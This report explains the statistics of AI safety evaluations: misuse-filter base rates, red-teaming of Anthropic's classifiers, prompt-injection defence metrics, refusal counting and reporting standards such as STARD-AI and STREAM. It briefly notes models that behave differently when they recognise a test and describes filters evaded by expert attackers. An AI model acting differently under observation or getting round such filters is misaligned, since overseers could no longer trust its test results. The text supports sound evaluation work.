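Suppose testers send a model 300 harmful requests and it refuses every one. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 1% is roughly the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. More generally, if *n* trials produce no failures, the upper limit *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million harmful requests. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without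 a failure.

The calculation assumes that the testers would notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the side effects of treatments, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when they report none. If an automated grader detects only a fifth of failures, as the one that checked AI agents' transactions did, 300 trials with no detected failures are compatible with a failure rate of 5%. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers used 10 requests and reworded each one 30 times, the 300 trials may provide little more evidence than 10 would, and the upper limit for 10 trials is 26%.

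The limit also applies only to situations like those tested. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic paid outsiders to attack filters that protect its models against misuse. For one version, they submitted 569,000 queries without finding an attack that got highly detailed answers to all eight target questions. More expert attackers outside the programme did find such attacks, with substantial effort. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which is a problem of applicability.

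### A hundred harmful requests in 10 million

A misuse filter is a screening test for a very rare condition. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 10,000 | 10,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,905 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

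Only 95 of the 10,095 flags are right, or 0.9%. A flag is 950 times as likely for a harmful request as for a harmless one, but harmless requests are about 100,000 times as common. Halving the false positive rate would raise the share of correct flags only to 1.9%.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the service does after a flag. If it only declines to answer, it may be reasonable to accept 10,000 unhelpful replies in 10 million to stop 95 dangerous ones. If it closes accounts or calls the police, nearly everyone it acts against will be innocent.

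A second test can reduce the false alarms, as a biopsy does after a suspicious scan. In one of Anthropic's designs, a first filter that uses little compute passes about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one. If the second filter flags 1% of the harmless requests it receives, the overall false positive rate is 0.1%. But a request that the first filter misses never reaches the second. If the first catches 98% of harmful requests and the second catches 97% of the ones it receives, together they catch 95%.

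### What the published rates leave out

Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. If harmful requests are as rare as in the example, that 0.05% is almost exactly the system's false positive rate. For detection, they mainly report how often attackers found a serious weakness, which was 13 times in 695,000 queries against the previous design and twice in 226,000 against an intermediate one. The second rate is about half the first, but with only two events the difference could easily be due to chance.

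This result depends on the attackers' skill and persistence, and somebody who finds one weakness can use it for many requests. It is therefore not a detection rate, and readers can't combine it with the 0.05% to work out how many harmful requests in real traffic get through.

A false positive rate averaged over all traffic can also hide large differences between users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's report on the earlier generation, gives a false positive rate of 1.50% on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% on a harder set. A filter that almost never flags the average user's harmless questions might therefore flag a research chemist's often. In the report, larger filters generally had lower false positive rates on such questions.

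SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol after its limited release measured both kinds of error. The model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts and responded correctly to 99% of safe ones. The best models on this test refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. If GPT-5.6 Sol's rates applied to the example, the safeguards would miss 34 of the 100 harmful requests and refuse about 100,000 harmless ones. The 100,000 figure is probably much too high, because the safe prompts were about biology and most ordinary requests are not. SecureBio's summary omits the number of prompts, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. It also omits the results for "dual-use" prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses and are presumably the hardest to judge.

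A system's detection and false positive rates can vary greatly depending on what counts as a detection. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a filter that could block a request or send it to a human reviewer. If both actions count as detections, the filter caught 94.77% of attacks with a false positive rate of 11.70%. If only blocks count, the same run gives rates of 0.80% and 1.51%. Neither pair of rates shows that the filter sent 68.5% of the test requests to a reviewer. The published figures imply that about 70% of the test requests were attacks. In ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare, the filter would still send about 10% of requests to a reviewer.

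Refusals cause similar confusion when a model itself does the screening. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 declined to assess 76% of hazardous items and 7% of harmless ones. The detection rate changes about tenfold depending on whether refusals count as detections or are excluded from the calculation.

### Looking only at what the filter flagged

Reviewers who check only flagged requests can find the filter's false alarms but none of its misses. In the example, they would confirm 95 harmful requests but could not tell whether the filter had missed 5 or 5,000. This is an extreme form of verification bias, because nobody checks any unflagged requests.

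Checking a random sample of unflagged requests and scaling up the result, as in the Begg and Greenes correction, works poorly when harm is this rare. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 unflagged requests and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of unflagged requests, or about 3,000, could still be harmful. The filter's sensitivity could then be anywhere from 3% to 100%. Reviewers would have to read about six million requests to show by random sampling that the filter had missed no more than five harmful ones.

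Reviewers can do better by focusing on the unflagged requests most likely to be harmful, such as those that scored just below the threshold, if they correct for the uneven sampling. They can also insert known harmful requests and count how many the filter catches. Neither method will find kinds of misses that nobody thought to look for. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of changes to cybersecurity rules, sampled unflagged items from four groups and estimated that 89% of the misses were in one group, where its authors had expected their method to fail. The sample was small, with only nine items from that group, but the result is a reason to sample each kind of case separately.

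Developers' reports of misuse have the same gap. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company describing its cases as "the most notable and novel threat activity we've identified to date". Such cases show that people try to misuse the models and that Anthropic catches some attempts, but they don't show what share it catches.

Some requests never pass through a filter. Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors may be much less likely than other users to ask for something harmful, but the filters could not have caught any harmful requests in those exchanges, whatever their sensitivity in testing.

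## Which reporting standards would make such claims trustworthy?

Readers can find the faults described so far only if researchers report enough about what they did. A reporting guideline lists the facts a paper should include, such as how the team chose its patients and who checked the diagnoses. Collins (2025), in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction model studies using artificial intelligence*, argues that readers need enough information to reach their own conclusions, since a paper is often the only tangible evidence that anyone did the study.

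A study can follow a reporting guideline and still have unsound methods. For example, a team that tests an AI on cases from a teaching file complies with the guideline if it reports this, but its case mix is wrong for a claim about ordinary patients. Judging how much that matters requires an appraisal tool such as QUADAS-3. Guidelines may still improve some studies indirectly, because a team that must report when it set its threshold has a reason to set it before testing.

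### STARD-AI

In September 2025, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues extended the STARD 2015 checklist to AI in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. They reviewed the literature, surveyed experts and consulted patients and the public. More than 240 people then took part in a Delphi process, in which participants rate proposed items over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. After a consensus meeting, a steering committee settled the final list.

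STARD 2015 has 30 numbered items and STARD-AI has 40. Sounderajah and colleagues added or modified 18 items, counting sub-items. Most of the new ones cover where the data came from, who labelled them, which devices recorded them and how the team processed them. Others cover how the developers trained and tested the AI, who is meant to use it, and whether its outputs are available for audit.

STARD 2015 already included many of the items that expose the faults described in earlier sections. It requires papers to report whether they enrolled consecutive patients, how severe the disease was, and what other conditions people without it had. These details would reveal a study that compared patients with advanced cancer to healthy volunteers. STARD-AI also asks whether the data match the patients for whom the AI is intended. A diagram of how participants moved through the study can reveal verification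 bias by showing how many never received the reference standard. STARD 2015 also requires papers to distinguish thresholds set in advance from exploratory ones and to include the two-by-two table, so readers can calculate specificity even if the abstract omits it.

However, none of the 40 items mentions a human comparison group. A team could complete the items on the index test twice, once for the AI and once for the doctors, but no item requires this. A paper could therefore satisfy every item without stating how much time the doctors had or whether they could look anything up.

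STARD-AI also doesn't fully suit commercial language models. Under it, researchers should report how the developers trained the AI and give enough detail to repeat the test. But a hospital team usually can't find out what was in the training data, and can't repeat the test once the company withdraws that version of the model.

### Guidelines for other stages of medical research

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* covers research that develops or evaluates language models for healthcare, which would include both headline studies of 2026. Its developers keep updating it as a "living guideline". According to *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, STARD-AI's developers left it to TRIPOD-AI, another guideline in the TRIPOD family, to cover models that estimate a person's risk of developing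 a disease.

DECIDE-AI, from 2022, applies at the next stage, when clinicians first use an AI with real patients on a small scale. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials such as MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial. Under CONSORT-AI, trial reports should state which version of the AI the team used and how its output influenced decisions about care.

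### Tests of dangerous abilities

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025, is the closest equivalent to STARD for the reports that developers release with new models. Its 28 criteria cover chemical and biological benchmarks. Some resemble STARD items, such as reporting how many questions the test has and whether anyone checked an automated grader against human graders. Others are specific to safety claims: developers should state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and how long they had to interpret the results before release.

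Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied these criteria to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so only 23 count. Eight were each fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only partly. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and fully describing how the testers tried to get the model's best performance.

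| Model report | Criteria at least partly met, for its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test that requires a single correct answer. It omitted results from the harder version that the test's developers recommend, which requires every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Leaving out these results hid an improvement and so made the safety report falsely reassuring.

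Google's report included no human scores, so Reed and colleagues added them. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. But on the virology test, the experts took the harder version and the model took the easier one, which biases the comparison in the model's favor. Reed and colleagues disclose this in a caption, so a careful reader can discount that result.

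All three reviewers had helped write STREAM, though they sent their ratings to the companies for comment. The reports also came out before STREAM, so the results show developers' starting point, not whether they have complied since. The reviewers had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed.

More recent evidence covers AI benchmarks in general. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the model's settings. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported results, the developers' records contained none of these details and the outsiders' contained 16.6%. These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because they come from public databases, which may lack details that a developer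 gave in a long report.

### Official guidance

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* that the draft advises evaluators to document what they want to measure, report margins of error and avoid claims that go beyond the test.

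In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University argue that average accuracy is not enough, because an AI with a 70% success rate might always fail the same 30% of tasks or fail unpredictably on different tasks each time. Users can work around failures only if they can predict them. The researchers therefore recommend running each task several times, and they used five runs in their own work.

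In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published more detailed advice. *Best Practice* (2026) recommends using separate questions for adjusting the prompts and for the final test, recording every setting that evaluators tried and discarded, and checking automated graders against human judgment. However, it excludes assessments of whether AI can do specialised work at a professional level and studies of how much AI helps people, the two kinds of study behind most of the claims in earlier sections.

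NIST has begun to fill one of these gaps. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, invites comments until 22 February on a draft about measuring "uplift", the improvement in what people can do when they have a system's help. ("SI" is short for superintelligence.) The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August, but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026) appeared, so outsiders could not check whether a test followed it.

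### Which fault does each standard expose?

The table compares STARD-AI with STREAM and the international network's guidance. The last column lists useful facts that none of the three explicitly requests.

| Fault | STARD-AI | STREAM or the network | Missing from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case mix | How patients entered the study, severity, alternative diagnoses, match with intended users | Number of questions, an example, range of difficulty | Whether anyone chose cases because a person or an AI had failed them |
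| Reference standard | What it was, why the team chose it, who labelled the data, blinding | How experts wrote the grading rules, how often graders agreed | An estimate of how often the answer key is wrong |
| Verification | Participant diagram, missing results | Little, since every benchmark question has an answer | For misuse filters, how many unflagged requests anyone checked |
| Threshold and specificity | When the team set the threshold, two-by-two table, margins of error | Which scores would rule an ability in or out | How many false alarms are acceptable for one more detection |
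| Human comparator | Nothing specific | Who the people were, how the team recruited them, how their test differed | A margin of error that allows for a different group of experts |
| Leakage | Training and test data, differences between datasets | Private questions, separate tuning and test sets | Separate results for cases the model cannot have seen |
| Selective reporting | Registration, protocol, planned and exploratory analyses | Registration, discarded settings, results under other conditions | A list of all the tests run, including unpublished ones |

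The checklist for human baselines by Wei and colleagues covers the human side in much more detail, but its recommendations are not a condition of publication. A team comparing AI with doctors would currently need to combine it with STARD-AI.

### An adequate disclosure

Suppose a company claims that its AI detects more wrist fractures on X-rays than emergency doctors do. With invented figures, an adequate disclosure might look like this:

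| Fault | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| Case mix | We enrolled all 1,010 adults who had an X-ray for a wrist injury at four hospitals from February to April 2026. We removed no case for being too easy or too hard. Of the 1,000 with a confirmed result, 300 had a fracture. |
| Reference standard | Two radiologists read a CT scan of each wrist without seeing the AI's answer or the doctors'. Another pair reread 100 scans chosen at random and changed two results. |
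| Verification | Ten patients missed the CT scan. Even if all ten had fractures that only the doctors saw, the AI would still lead by 3.5 percentage points in sensitivity. |
| Threshold and specificity | We fixed the threshold on older X-rays. The AI found 276 fractures and raised 77 false alarms. The average doctor found 255 and raised 70. The hospitals had agreed in advance to accept up to five extra false alarms per extra fracture found. |
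| Human comparator | Twenty emergency doctors, drawn at random from the hospitals' staff, read every X-ray with the patient's notes and no time limit. The AI's lead in sensitivity was 7 points (95% interval 3 to 11, allowing for other patients and other doctors). |
| Leakage | We made the final version of the AI in January 2026, before anyone took these X-rays. None of the four hospitals supplied training data. |
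| Selective reporting | We registered our plan in January. We report every analysis, including one of patients over 75, in whom the AI did no better than the doctors. |

These details let a reader dispute the company's claim on the facts. Two changes among 100 reread scans suggest about 20 mistakes in all 1,000 reference results, nearly as many as the 21 extra fractures the AI found. The mistakes could erase the AI's lead only if almost all of them favoured it, which is unlikely because the radiologists saw neither the AI's answers nor the emergency doctors'. The more important limit is that the company compared the AI with emergency doctors, so the study doesn't support a claim about radiologists.

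### Do guidelines change what researchers report?

Studies of STARD suggest a modest improvement. *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies* measured how much of the original 2003 checklist heart-imaging papers reported:

| Type of scan | Before STARD | After STARD |
|---|---|---|
| MRI | 65.3% | 74.1% |
| CT | 61.6% | 79.0% |
| SPECT (a nuclear scan) | 71.9% | 71.5% |

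After adjustment for journal prestige, adherence to the STARD checklist was flat before 2003 and then rose by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The timing suggests that STARD may have caused the rise, but other changes in publishing could also have contributed. Reporting in SPECT studies did not improve, which suggests that the checklist doesn't help everywhere.

Results from other fields are less encouraging. *The quality of reporting of primary test accuracy studies in obstetrics and gynaecology* examined 300 papers. Most did not report how the researchers sampled participants, whether the people applying the reference standard knew the test result, or a table of results. The share of gynaecology papers identified as accuracy studies was 64.8% before STARD and 64.7% after it. Only 17 gynaecology papers came from the later period, so the margin of error was about 25 points either way.

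Requiring the STARD checklist seems to improve reporting more than recommending it. A study of 66 papers from before and after the journal *Radiology* made the checklist mandatory found significantly better reporting afterwards (*Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use* STARD?). The same research group had earlier examined 114 papers in *European Radiology*, which only encourages authors to use it (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2022), *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy*). Papers in *Radiology* reported more items on average, though the two journals may also attract different authors.

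Even so, the typical *Radiology* paper in the study reported only 18.5 of 29 items. Reporting was weak on thresholds set in advance, missing results, sample size calculations and two-by-two tables, which are among the items a reader most needs to detect bias. The average can therefore rise with little progress on the items that matter most. STARD-AI is probably too new for a similar before-and-after study to be informative.

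### Is it just box-ticking?

Authors usually complete a checklist by noting where each item appears in the paper. This shows that they addressed the item, but not that they did so adequately. In one completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, a team that had trained an AI on sound recordings left nine entries blank, including those for the planned sample size, the analysis of errors and fairness, the registration number, the protocol and the availability of data. Some of this information may appear elsewhere, since journals often collect funding details separately.

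An editor can quickly see from the blanks in the checklist what to ask for, but the checklist achieves little if nobody asks. Journals could refuse to send a paper for review until the authors supply the two-by-two table and the protocol, or explain why either is missing. Requiring seven answers, one for each fault in the table above, would probably do more good than a list of 40 optional items.

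Long forms also take time to fill in, and Reuel and colleagues argue that this is why developers have rarely adopted them. Their system extracts details automatically from existing records and shows which are missing. This takes less work, but software can't extract facts that nobody recorded, such as how the experts prepared.

### Registration and hidden test sets

If a team registers a plan with its question, cases and main measure before it knows the results, readers can see what it later changed or left out. The international network calls this best practice for AI evaluation and recommends that evaluators draft and approve the plan before they start working with the model.

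Registering a study plan in advance is less convincing for AI than for a drug trial. Patients take months to respond to a drug, but an AI can read 1,000 stored scans in an afternoon, so a team could run the test, see that the AI outperformed the experts, and then register the plan. Readers can rule this out only if the team had no access to the test data when it registered, because the patients had not yet been scanned or somebody else held the test set.

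NIST launched a programme of the second kind in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the agency will supply exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* reports that it will start with models that interpret images. Hidden data also make leakage much less likely. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends withholding a large proportion of a test, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

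Scoring a model only on held-back questions makes the score less precise. The international network suggests, as a starting point, using 70% to 80% of the questions to adjust prompts and settings and 20% to 30% for the final score. For a test with 322 questions, like the original Virology Capabilities Test, that leaves 64 to 97 for the final score. The margin of error on a score near 50% would then be 10 to 12 percentage points, compared with about 5.5 for the full test. The network notes that the number of tuning questions matters more than the percentage, so a team with a very large set of questions can use a smaller share for tuning.

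Hiding a test also makes mistakes in its answer key harder to find. OpenAI's engineers could identify the broken problems in SWE-bench Verified because they had access to the problems and the tests. A hidden test needs outside reviewers who can see the questions and publish an estimate of how many are faulty.

### Models that are replaced before the study appears

Peer review can take longer than a model stays in use, as it did for the o1 study published in *Science*. Critics may reasonably question spending a year on a careful report about an obsolete product.

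A model's score goes out of date sooner than the rest of the study. If researchers keep the cases, the reference standard, the experts' answers and the scoring rules, they can test a new model in days. Radiology's Last Exam did this in 2025 by testing Gemini 3.0 Pro on the cases it had already given GPT-5. Journals could approve such a protocol once and then publish a short update for each new model.

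The experts' results also become outdated, though more slowly, as doctors get new tools and training. Each time a team learns its score on the same hidden cases, it can adjust its next model to do better on them. A protocol for repeated use therefore needs a supply of new cases, such as the patients who arrive each month, and some old ones to check whether the new cases are harder.

### Disclosure that could help an attacker

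A full account of a biological weapons test might teach somebody how to make a weapon, and a full account of a filter test might show how to get past the filter. This is a good reason to withhold some details, but developers could also use it to hide a weak test.

STREAM proposes that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example question with the dangerous parts removed. The Canadian guidance lists separately what evaluators should tell the public, trusted institutions and the developer. It recommends that evaluators describe how they made and checked the questions, even when the questions must stay secret.

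Most of the facts a reader needs to judge a comparison would rarely help an attacker. These include the number of questions, the experts' qualifications, the time they had, the number of attempts the model made and the margin of error. A developer that omits them on security grounds should have to explain why.

### Developers who test their own products

Companies that sell AI systems also publish most of the evidence about them, and outsiders seldom repeat the tests. In Reuel and colleagues' data, 98.2% of the pairs of a model and a benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings may explain many of these differences, so they aren't evidence of dishonesty, but they show how little a reader can learn from a single unexplained score.

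Disclosing conflicts of interest, as the Canadian guidance recommends, gives readers a reason to be careful, but better evidence requires outsiders with enough access to run their own tests. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

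These arrangements are much better than self-reporting, because an evaluator inside the company can ask which tests it ran but did not publish, which a checklist cannot reveal. But the companies still choose the evaluators and can limit what readers see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, an early example, used internal data to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers have an independent judgment but must largely take it on trust. If a second evaluator with the same access worked separately, readers could see whether both reached the same conclusion from the hidden evidence.
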